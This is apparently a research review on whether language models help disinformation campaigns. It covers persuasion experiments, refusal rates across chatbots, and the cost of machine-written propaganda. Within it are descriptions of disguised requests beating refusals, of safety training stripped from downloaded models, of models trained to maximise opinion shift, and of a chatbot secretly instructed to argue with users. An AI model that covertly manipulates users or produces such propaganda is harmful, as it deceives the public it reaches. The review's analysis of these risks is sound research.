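Published accounts differ on the sample size and the size of the effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports a sample of around 1,700 people, while Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports 1,171 Americans. The larger figure may include people whose answers the researchers later dropped, but this is a guess. Breaking Defense reports that readers of the messages were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions, while CSET's own summary, which is probably the better source, reports that opposition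 doubled.

The size of the effect depends on how many people opposed sanctions without the messages. A doubling from 10% would mean the messages moved 10 people in every 100, and a doubling from 25% would mean they moved 25. Dunhill adds that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% when they already agreed with the position.

The messages were also mostly opinions. One message against sanctions warned that sanctions would make it harder to work with China on climate change, an argument a columnist might make in good faith. So the survey is evidence that GPT-3 could write effective political arguments, but it doesn't show that readers would believe invented events. The accounts mention a control group but no group that read arguments by human writers, so it isn't clear whether a person would have done better. Musser also said the researchers didn't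 know how long the effect would last.

### Selected outputs and skilled operators

The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) was an early objection to the coverage of the study. It argued that GPT-3's articles were useless for deceiving anyone and that people had to select heavily from its tweets. It also argued that troll farms already knew their best talking points, so they had no use for a machine as likely to produce gibberish as sense.

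The researchers largely agreed that a disinformation campaign would still need people. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their view that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a campaign around the 2016 American election. They imagined managers reviewing a machine's output and choosing what to distribute. A machine that needs this supervision can still be useful, because an editor also has to choose from what human writers produce.

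CSET's summary doesn't say what share of the outputs were usable. *Disinformation at Scale*, a set of slides that Lohn and Musser (2021) showed at a security conference, presents "selected results" without a count of the rejects. Suppose it takes five seconds to read and judge a tweet. If half the tweets are usable, finding each usable one takes ten seconds. If one in fifty is usable, it takes more than four minutes, and a practised propagandist could have written one in that time. Kreps and McCain's three or four stories out of 20 come closest to a measure of usable output, but they were looking for the best stories, not counting how many were good enough.

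The Georgetown researchers were also specialists in disinformation, and CSET credits part of GPT-3's success to "an adept operator and editor". An amateur would probably have done worse. But state propaganda agencies have skilled operators too, so this seems a minor objection for the campaigns the researchers had in mind. They considered their results a low estimate, because a government would have more money and fewer scruples.

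The small samples and the researchers' role as judges are more serious problems. Five rewritten articles can show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it works. The evidence on wedging is largely the researchers' own opinion of text they had helped produce. The results for short messages are more convincing, because reiteration needed little selection and the survey tested GPT-3's arguments on strangers. In 2021, GPT-3 was a plausible tool for filling a social media feed but a poor one for writing long articles.

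### Which GPT-3 did they test?

The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper was a base model, which OpenAI offered as davinci. By early 2021, OpenAI also offered versions tuned to follow instructions, which people also called GPT-3. CSET's summary doesn't specify which version the researchers used.

Given the study's date, the researchers probably used the base model for most of it, and two of the tasks suit a base model. Continuing a set of tweets is exactly what a base model does. The QAnon prompt included an instruction, but six examples followed it, and a base model can treat the whole prompt as a list with a heading. Rewriting a news story on request is a more natural task for a tuned model, so the manipulation results are the least certain to apply to base models.

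| Test | Model | Was it a base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Zellers and colleagues | Grover | Yes, trained only on news |
| Kreps and colleagues | GPT-2 | Yes |
| Middlebury, 2019 | GPT-2 | Yes, then trained further on extremist writing |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | GPT-3 | Yes |
| CSET, most tasks | GPT-3 | Probably |
| CSET, part of the elaboration task | GPT-2 | Yes, then trained further on news |

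*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger persuasion experiment and avoids the ambiguity by naming its model as GPT-3 davinci, which is still the base model from 2020.

Tests of newer base models have often addressed a different question. Wang and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, studied harmful answers in general rather than whether readers would believe a news story. None of the reader tests above used a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, which is far larger than GPT-3 and six years newer. As models grew from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, readers found it harder to recognise their stories as machine-written, so a 2026 base model should write short fake news at least as well as GPT-3 did. It would probably also keep a long article coherent for longer, but this is an extrapolation from older models, not a test result.

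## Does the text persuade people?

In surveys, the text does persuade people. Americans who read a short propaganda article written by GPT-3's base model agreed with its claim nearly as often as those who read real propaganda from a Russian or Iranian campaign. It is much less clear whether such articles change people's minds when they come across them in ordinary life.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

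Goldstein and colleagues started with six articles of 151 to 308 words, on subjects such as American drone strikes, sanctions and the war in Syria. Journalists or researchers had traced all six to covert campaigns that were probably aligned with a state. For each subject, the team gave GPT-3 davinci three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, then a sentence or two from the original article that stated its main point. This prompt has the same structure as the Little Ambling one, but uses propaganda instead of village notices. GPT-3 wrote three articles per subject, 18 in all. The team discarded any that were far too long or too short, but otherwise used whatever GPT-3 produced.

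In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person rated the main claims of four of the six articles without reading anything about them, and these answers served as the control. The person then read an article on each of the other two subjects, written by either the original propagandists or GPT-3, and rated those claims too. Several of the claims were false or debatable.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim | Rise over control |
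|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% | – |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two that missed the claim | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three per subject | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

Without human selection, GPT-3's articles had about 83% of the effect of the real propaganda. Two of the 18 articles never made the intended claim, and excluding them left a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Editing the prompt worked about as well as excluding those articles. The real propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers cleaned up the three examples in the prompt and replaced the excerpt with a plain statement of the claim.

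The 52.7% figure is less convincing because the researchers used respondents' answers to pick the best article on each subject, which a propagandist couldn't do without running a survey first. Picking articles this way also favours those that scored well by chance. If about 400 people read each one, the top scorer of three equally good articles would score, on average, about two points above their true average, so some of the five-point lead over real propaganda is probably luck.

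Sixteen of the 18 articles were usable. That 89% is a better estimate of the share of usable output than anything in the earlier tests, but with so few articles the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 97%. The figure also leaves out the articles that the team rejected for length.

Unlike the Georgetown survey on sanctions, this experiment compared the model with human writers and used articles that made factual claims as well as arguments. But the real propaganda was fairly easy to match, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written. GPT-3's articles were rated at least as highly on both measures. The researchers also asked about each claim soon after people had read an article asserting it, often on a subject they probably knew little about, so some who agreed may have meant only that they had just read it.

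### Telling true posts from false ones

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested whether readers can recognise a falsehood when they are looking for one. They collected 220 posts on 11 subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false posts. In late 2022, 697 people recruited through Facebook adverts judged whether posts were accurate and whether a person had written them.

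Respondents believed 8% of the false posts written by people and 11% of those written by GPT-3, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was larger for true posts. Respondents recognised 72% of the human ones as true and 84% of GPT-3's. Judging by these figures, GPT-3 would help a health agency more than a propagandist. The comparison favours GPT-3, though, because the human posts came from random Twitter users, and a health agency's own posts might have done better.

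Respondents couldn't tell who had written what. They took about 63% of the human posts to be human, and 63% of GPT-3's as well.

Spitale and colleagues identify the model only as GPT-3. Their prompts were requests, such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real", so it was probably a tuned version. The model complied with 99 of 101 requests for true posts and 80 of 102 requests for false ones. They suspect that its training text contained a lot of debunking on some subjects, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, which made accurate posts more likely. If the model was tuned, its post-training could explain the lower rate for false posts equally well.

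Spitale and colleagues' survey was also a quiz. The advert for their pilot invited people to find out whether they could tell accurate information from misinformation, and respondents in the main survey knew they would get a score. They spent about 20 seconds or more on each post. People scrolling through a feed are much less careful, so they would probably miss more falsehoods, whether a person or a model wrote them.

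### What makes a model persuasive

GPT-3 is now old, and one might expect a much larger model to be much more persuasive. For short messages this seems to be wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues, and tested them on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. The effect grew with the logarithm of the model's size, with a coefficient of 1.26, so each doubling added

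1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.9 points

Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters increases persuasiveness as much as going from 500 billion to a trillion. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

The larger models were more persuasive mostly because they were better at writing messages that were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The researchers scored each message on these criteria. After they controlled for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores.

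This helps to explain the results for davinci. A few articles that missed the point lowered its average, and without the two that never made the claim, the rest were about as persuasive as real propaganda. So for short text, post-training may mainly raise the share of usable outputs, and a person can get a similar result by discarding the failures. Basic tuning also takes few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a base model on 10,000 examples from a public instruction dataset, and its messages were as persuasive as those of Meta's tuned version of Llama 2.

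Models have more room to improve their persuasiveness in conversation than in single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining increased the persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

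The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Having them imitate successful conversations gave no significant gain. A more effective method used a second model to predict how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's view, then sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The charts label the Llama without this persuasion training "Base", but it had already been trained on 100,000 chat conversations, so it wasn't a base model in the usual sense.

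Tests of a bare base model therefore understate what a determined operator could build from one, though it is harder to say by how much. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations in which people had reported their views. A state agency could afford to collect similar data and might use a downloadable model to pick the replies, but this would take a lot of work. The experiment also tested replies in a conversation and did not train a model to write more persuasive fake news. The gain there might well be smaller, since short messages already seem to be about as persuasive as they can get.

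The most successful instruction told the models to use facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and the models that made the most checkable claims tended to persuade best. The instruction also made the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under it, compared with 78% under the others. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. The largest Llama made more false claims when told to fabricate information, but was no more persuasive. A propagandist who only wants to shift opinion may do just as well with a large number of mostly true claims, which a safety-trained model has less reason to refuse.

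Tests published in 2026 have mostly confirmed that chatbots persuade:

- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The video lasted a minute at most, so this wasn't an even contest.
- *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a win over skilled human persuaders in the same medium.
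- PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a contrary result, in which interactive chats and personalised messages did no better than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise gained less than a point from personalisation, but the two experiments disagree about conversation.

These experiments used chatbots. The direct test would repeat Goldstein and colleagues' comparison with a base model from 2026, but no one seems to have done this yet.

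### From a survey to a feed

Survey experiments guarantee that people see the text. In ordinary life most people never see a given article, and many who do scroll past it. Those who read it may forget it or soon read the opposite. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that researchers have concentrated on the effect per reader and neglected how many people a message reaches. Roughly,

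average change in the public = share who read it × change among readers × share of the change that lasts

If 2% of the intended audience read the article and 40% of the effect survives a month, GPT-3's 19.1-point effect becomes an average change of 19.1 × 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.15 points, which is 15 people in every 10,000. The 2% is invented. The 40% is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured for conversations with GPT-4o, where 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The effect of articles may fade faster. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week.

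Conversations with a model can change what people do as well as how they answer surveys. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), such conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, these people had sat through the conversation as part of a study, so the result doesn't show how many people would engage with a model's text elsewhere.

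*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion outside a survey. The researchers built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey.

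The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by one.

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. But the estimated effect on those who did receive an argument was only 0.068. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 when the persuasion was open, and they came up while people were busy with something else. Their effect also faded. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for such a conversation within a day of the final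 survey, though this group wasn't random.

Velez and colleagues' experiment shows how much of a survey effect can disappear when attention is optional, but it doesn't justify dividing Goldstein and colleagues' 19 points by ten. A propagandist posting articles can be blunter than a chatbot that has to stay on the user's topic, and can target people who already follow the subject. But readers in a feed can leave after one line, whereas Velez and colleagues paid their participants to keep chatting.

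To close the gap for fake news, researchers would have to place articles at random in people's real feeds, among the usual competing posts, and ask for their views weeks later in a survey with no obvious connection. One group would need to get human-written propaganda, since otherwise the experiment couldn't show what the model added. It would also have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple experiment needs about

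n = 16 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.36 takes about 120 people per group, and an effect of 0.034 takes nearly 14,000. Velez and colleagues managed with 2,566 in their main comparison, probably because they had measured people's views beforehand, and even so the lower end of their margin of error was zero. Detecting whether repeated doses add up is harder still, and Baum and colleagues concluded that it would take an unrealistic number of respondents. A social media company could find enough people easily, but it would have to show disinformation to its own users.

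## How differently do safety-trained models behave?

Most chatbots will write disinformation if someone asks for it in ordinary words. A few refuse often, and the same model may refuse most requests in one test and none in another. Safety training works much more reliably against requests for help with weapons or crimes, which are easier to recognise.

### Ten models in 2023

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked ten tuned models for news articles supporting 20 stories that fact-checkers had debunked. The stories covered COVID-19, other health scares, the war in Ukraine, American elections and regional subjects. Each model wrote six articles per story, three from a title alone and three from a title with a paragraph of background, for a total of 1,200.

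Members of the research team read the 840 articles by seven of the models. They scored each one on a five-point scale for how much it resembled a news article, how much it agreed with the false story and whether it added plausible new arguments. They also noted when a model refused to write the article or added a warning that it was untrue or machine-written.

| Model (120 requests each) | Refusals | Articles with a warning | Neither |
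|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 35 | 11 | 74 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 12 | 105 |
| Vicuna, OPT-IML and three tuned versions of GPT-3 | 0 | 0 | 120 each |

Falcon, a downloadable model from Abu Dhabi, was the only one that tended to argue against the false stories. Vicuna, another downloadable model, and the largest GPT-3 (a later, tuned version, not the base model that Goldstein and colleagues used) rarely did, and they wrote convincing articles with new supporting arguments. Their developers had evidently taught them to follow instructions but not to refuse requests like these. Warnings are also much less useful than refusals, because a propagandist can easily delete them. ChatGPT refused 2.5% of the requests.

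GPT-4 scored the other three models, including itself. It counted 42 refusals from Llama 2, one from GPT-4 and none from Mistral, but its scoring was unreliable. In Falcon's output, it counted 52 warnings where people had found 11, and 17 refusals where they had found 35.

Results like these go out of date quickly. In a preliminary run in March 2023, ChatGPT refused or added a warning 25 times out of 120, compared with 15 in the published test. Vykopal and colleagues think OpenAI's further training changed the model between the two tests.

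Chatbots in general seem to have become more compliant after that. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had changed their chatbots to decline fewer prompts and had connected them to the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at more than 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard mixes innocent questions with requests a propagandist might make, so these aren't refusal rates, and part of the rise probably came from chatbots repeating what they found on unreliable websites.

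### The spread between models

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, used 324 false stories to collect about 1.6 million texts from eight tuned models in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some requests asked only for an article, but most also asked the model to adapt it to one of 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political leaning.

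The researchers report a "jailbreak rate", a term that usually refers to tricking a model out of a refusal. Here it means the share of texts that were fluent articles with no warning, so it mostly measures how often a model did as it was told. Without a reader profile, the rates were:

- 98% for xAI's Grok-2
- 84% for GPT-4o
- 76% for a small Llama 3
- 54% for a small Gemma 2
- 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

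Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen had rates between 86% and 90%. Adding a profile raised the overall rate from 78% to 82%. Gemma's rate rose by ten percentage points, while Llama's fell slightly.

The models produced broken texts more often than they refused. The team labelled 424 texts by hand and found that 79 were incomplete, nonsensical or in the wrong language. Of the other 345, 270 were articles without a warning, 24 were articles with a warning and 51 were refusals. Five of the eight models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably produce fewer broken texts.

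*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, covers newer models and one whose safety training had been deliberately removed. The table gives the share of prompts that led each model to produce text that broke the rules. "Other harmful content" includes criminal planning, illegal weapons, drugs, hate speech and self-harm.

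| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Model with its safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

Qwen3 almost never helped with crime or weapons but wrote misinformation for three prompts in five, and Gemini's results are similar. Both developers can clearly train a model to refuse, so they either put less effort into training it to refuse misinformation requests or found that much harder.

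The stripped model also did only slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1 on misinformation, but far worse on everything else. All the misinformation scores are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 prompts per model. If so, the gap of about six points between these two models is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The report has no scores for the stripped model with its safety training intact, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. Still, the small gap suggests that some widely used models have little resistance to producing misinformation in the first place.

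The scores combine results from plain requests and several kinds of disguised ones, so they don't measure how the models respond to plain requests alone. Across all the models and subjects, plain requests worked 12% of the time and the most effective disguise worked 48% of the time. The centre ran the tests with Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming results. But the order of the models is plausible, and Claude also refused most often in Leite and colleagues' test.

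People can remove the safety training from a model they have downloaded, as the last row shows, which limits how much refusals can add to a campaign's costs. Some hosted models also have few safeguards to begin with. *Breaking Bad* describes how researchers got persuasive false posts about COVID-19 from Gab AI, a chatbot on a social network with minimal moderation.

### Results for 2026 models

The most favourable results come from a developer testing its own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, the scores fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90%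 for Sonnet 4.6.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports almost the opposite result from a simulated social network in which models were told to write posts asserting made-up claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 13 of 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for three. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5 and six downloadable Qwen and Llama models, never refused.

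*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write arguments containing logical fallacies. GPT-5.5 and a Claude model refused most of these requests, while the other two refused almost none. However, GPT-5.5 never refused to write a false post.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this gap, though the Claude versions also differed between the tests. Some DeflectBench prompts named the fallacy to use, which makes it obvious that the argument is supposed to be bad. At least part of the social network experiment involved posts about things that don't exist, and a request for one may contain nothing alarming because the post could easily be fiction or a draft advertisement. But the harmful requests in Anthropic's tests were attempts to break its published rules on elections, a subject it had clearly prepared for.

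GPT-5.5 and Claude also tended to refuse the same requests in DeflectBench. Across combinations of claim and prompt, their refusal rates had a correlation of 0.68, while no other pair of models reached 0.13. Refusals therefore depend heavily on the request, not just on chance. A propagandist whose message one strict model refuses will probably have trouble with another strict model too, but not with a permissive one.

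*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which ChatGPT complied with 44% of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship. The requests included fabricated news articles, networks of fake accounts and material to discourage voting. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 66%. One reply first declined to help suppress political dissidents, then explained how a surveillance system would identify protest organisers. A researcher who counted stock refusal phrases, as the LessWrong researchers did with base models, would have recorded that reply as a refusal.

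Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more often than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Why lies are hard to refuse

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals in general, models complied with 21% of harmful requests overall and only 5% of those about violent crime. Disinformation requests are harder to recognize because they often look exactly like legitimate ones.

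A novelist who needs a newspaper clipping, a fact-checking team testing its software and a resident who wants to frighten the neighbours could all request the same false report that the council will drain the village pond. The same text would suit all three, and the model has no information about how it is used afterwards.

Bayes' rule shows why reading the request more carefully doesn't help:

odds of bad intent after reading = odds before × (chance that a propagandist would write this / chance that an honest user would)

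If propagandists and honest users would word a request the same way, the wording doesn't change the odds that the sender is a propagandist. If one in 500 such requests comes from a propagandist, a model that refuses them all turns away 499 honest users for each propagandist. A request for nerve agent instructions is much stronger evidence of bad intent, and helping one malicious user could do so much harm that refusing everyone is worthwhile.

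Every request in these experiments came from someone with a legitimate purpose. Even the prompts from Leite and colleagues that openly called the article fake were sent to build a research dataset. A model with this information could reasonably have complied with every request, but doing so would have placed it last in every table.

A partisan column is even harder to recognize as disinformation, because every statement in it may be true. If a campaign publishes it under an invented name, the deception is in the byline, which the model might never be given.

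Some models seem to refuse requests because the claim is false, regardless of the user's intent. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and asked models to write articles about them in eight languages. When the models refused, they typically replied that the claim wasn't factual. Llama 3.3 wrote nearly all the requested articles about true claims, so it was partly distinguishing true from false.

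But a model can only recognise a falsehood if it has learned something about the subject. Both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were more cautious about the United States than about other places. The researchers inserted the names of 195 countries into the same set of claims and gave Llama 669,280 requests. In English, it complied with about 66% of those about the United States or Britain and 83% of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which the researchers used as a rough guide to how much of a model's training text is about a country. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for only about 13% of the variation. The language of a request could also change the rate by more than 30 percentage points.

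Vykopal and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023, when models were more likely to generate text supporting false stories about regional subjects than text supporting famous health hoaxes. A model's training data probably includes many debunkings of a famous hoax, but it can't include any of a newly invented rumour, which is the kind of story a disinformation campaign might well use.

Having a model search the web for supporting articles before it writes helps only partly. When Khan and colleagues tried this, the model wrote up to 53% fewer false articles, but it also rejected many true claims because the search often found nothing to confirm them. A strict rule against falsehood would also block a novelist who wants a fictional newspaper clipping.

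Safety-trained models refuse more often when a claim could hurt a particular person. In English, Llama complied with 41% of requests that named a public figure, 77% of those about a country and 88% of those about a religious group. Meta's Llama Guard, a separate model that checks requests before a chatbot answers them, shows the same tendency. The second version flagged 6% of the English requests as unsafe and the third flagged 43%, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. The third version could still miss a false claim about national employment figures, because such a claim defames nobody and fits none of the other categories.

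### More useful but less willing

A base model is more willing than a safety-trained one but less reliable. For a propagandist, both matter:

usable-output rate = share of requests the model attempts × share of attempts that are good enough

The 89% in this table comes from Goldstein and colleagues' test of short articles written by GPT-3's base model. The other quality figures are invented. The 98% and 52% are the compliance rates for Grok-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

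| Model and task | Attempts | Good enough | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, short article | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Base model, long article | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Permissive tuned model, either length | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Stricter tuned model, either length | 52% | 95% | 49% |

On these figures, the permissive tuned model produces the most usable text for both short and long articles. The base model produces more than the stricter tuned model for short articles but less for long ones. For a long article, a tuned model could refuse two requests in three and still produce more usable text than the base model.

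The formula leaves out some of the tuned model's advantages. A user can tell the tuned model to shorten the second paragraph or rewrite the text for older readers, whereas a base model needs new examples for many such changes. The formula also treats refusals as random, but they depend on the request, so a strict model may refuse a propagandist with one fixed message nearly every time or hardly ever.

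Safety training may also make a model's answers less useful when it does comply. In DeflectBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote a different fallacy from the one requested roughly half the time. The two permissive models instead put two or more fallacies into a third to a half of their answers.

Vykopal and colleagues planned to include base models but dropped them because they were "too erratic". They thought a model had to be able to follow instructions to produce disinformation. That view was probably too pessimistic, given the results Goldstein and colleagues got with examples. Wang and colleagues also found that base models shown examples scored about as high for harmfulness as chat models retrained for malicious use, although none of their 240 questions were about disinformation.

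The cleanest way to separate a model's usefulness from its willingness is to compare versions of it with and without safeguards. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for testing. In April 2026, it reported on whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. The fully trained models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and an early version of Mythos completed more than half the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction. Safety training evidently makes a large difference when the task is openly an influence operation.

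Later results vary by model. In July, Anthropic judged that the helpful-only Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run such an operation alone. In September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in a range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the model was trying to influence simulated people.

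A base model would probably do badly at a task like this, which takes a long series of steps. Propagandists who want a model that doesn't refuse can also choose a tuned one. The six Qwen and Llama models that wrote false posts about all 540 claims follow instructions and are free to download.

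## What does a model save a propagandist compared with a text editor or a hired writer?

On the best available estimate, a language model cuts the cost of writing short posts by roughly two-thirds, though writing is probably the smaller part of a campaign's costs. The saving on writing is larger than sceptics allow. They conclude that a model gives a propagandist very little, because people can also write whatever they want in a text editor, which nobody trains to refuse, and because writers are cheap, at least where the best-known troll farms have hired them.

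### The sceptic's comparison

Days after Meta's first LLaMA model was leaked, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that disinformation already costs so little to produce that making it cheaper would change little. People had been able to download slightly weaker models for years, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Less sinister misuse, such as AI-written student essays and a news site's error-filled investment advice, had come to light readily, which they took as a sign that malicious use wasn't going undetected. However, a state agency has better means of hiding its use than a student does.

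A text editor can be used to write anything, but the propagandist has to supply every word. A propagandist who hires a writer pays a wage instead. Either way, each post takes some of a person's time, and a model is worth using if it saves more on labor than it costs to run.

This is a question of marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures for open-weight models against older technologies, closed models or another reference point. The answer can depend on which reference point is used. A base model adds a lot for a propagandist who has only a text editor, less for one who already employs a team of writers, and perhaps nothing for one who can already download a similar model.

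Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who poses it, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, six studies fell short, including the main study of what models save propagandists.

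### What a post costs when a person writes it

Experts at a 2020 workshop disagreed about whether machine-written disinformation would be cheaper than human-written disinformation. Micah Musser, one of the Georgetown researchers who had tested GPT-3, tried to settle the question in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). His cost model covers only the writing of short social media posts, about 40 tokens each.

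If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs

w / L

Propaganda agencies don't publish their payrolls, so Musser relied on news reports about Russian ones:

- *BuzzFeed News* found advertisements from 2014 and 2015 in which the Internet Research Agency offered 40,000 roubles a month. In 2022 dollars that is between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour. The range is wide because the rouble collapsed in late 2014 and because a month's work could have meant anything from 160 to 240 hours.
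- An earlier *BuzzFeed* article put the agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, half of it for payment in cash, and its staff at 600. If the cash went on wages, they averaged $3.62 to $5.44 an hour.
- In 2022 a reporter from *Fontanka*, a St Petersburg news outlet, got through a job interview at an operation called Cyber Front Z. The pay came to between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour.

According to the reports, the quota was 200 comments a shift at Cyber Front Z, or 20 to 25 an hour, but only five or six tweets an hour for the Internet Research Agency's Twitter staff.

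Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of a propagandist's hourly wage (w), from $1.41 to $9.53, and the number of posts written per hour (L), from 5 to 25, with every value in each range equally likely. In these simulations, a post written by hand costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. That average is close to the 50 cents per post Chinese propagandists supposedly earn, though Musser cites research suggesting that most of them are salaried officials.

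The average combines two very different employers. Cyber Front Z set low pay and a high quota, so its comments cost roughly 7 to 11 cents each. Dividing the Internet Research Agency's average wage by its Twitter quota gives 72 to 87 cents per tweet. Some of that difference may not be real, since the staff who ran Twitter accounts presumably had other work too. But random draws that pair one employer's wages with the other's quota don't describe either of them. A sceptic who has Cyber Front Z in mind is right that its writers were very cheap.

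### What a post costs with a model

In the simplest case, nobody checks the output and a post costs only IC, the price of running the model once. At 2023 prices, 40 tokens from GPT-4 cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed up to 2.4 cents for propagandists who ran a model less efficiently on their own machines. Any one-off expense FC, such as adapting a downloaded model to the task, then pays for itself after

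FC / (w/L − IC)

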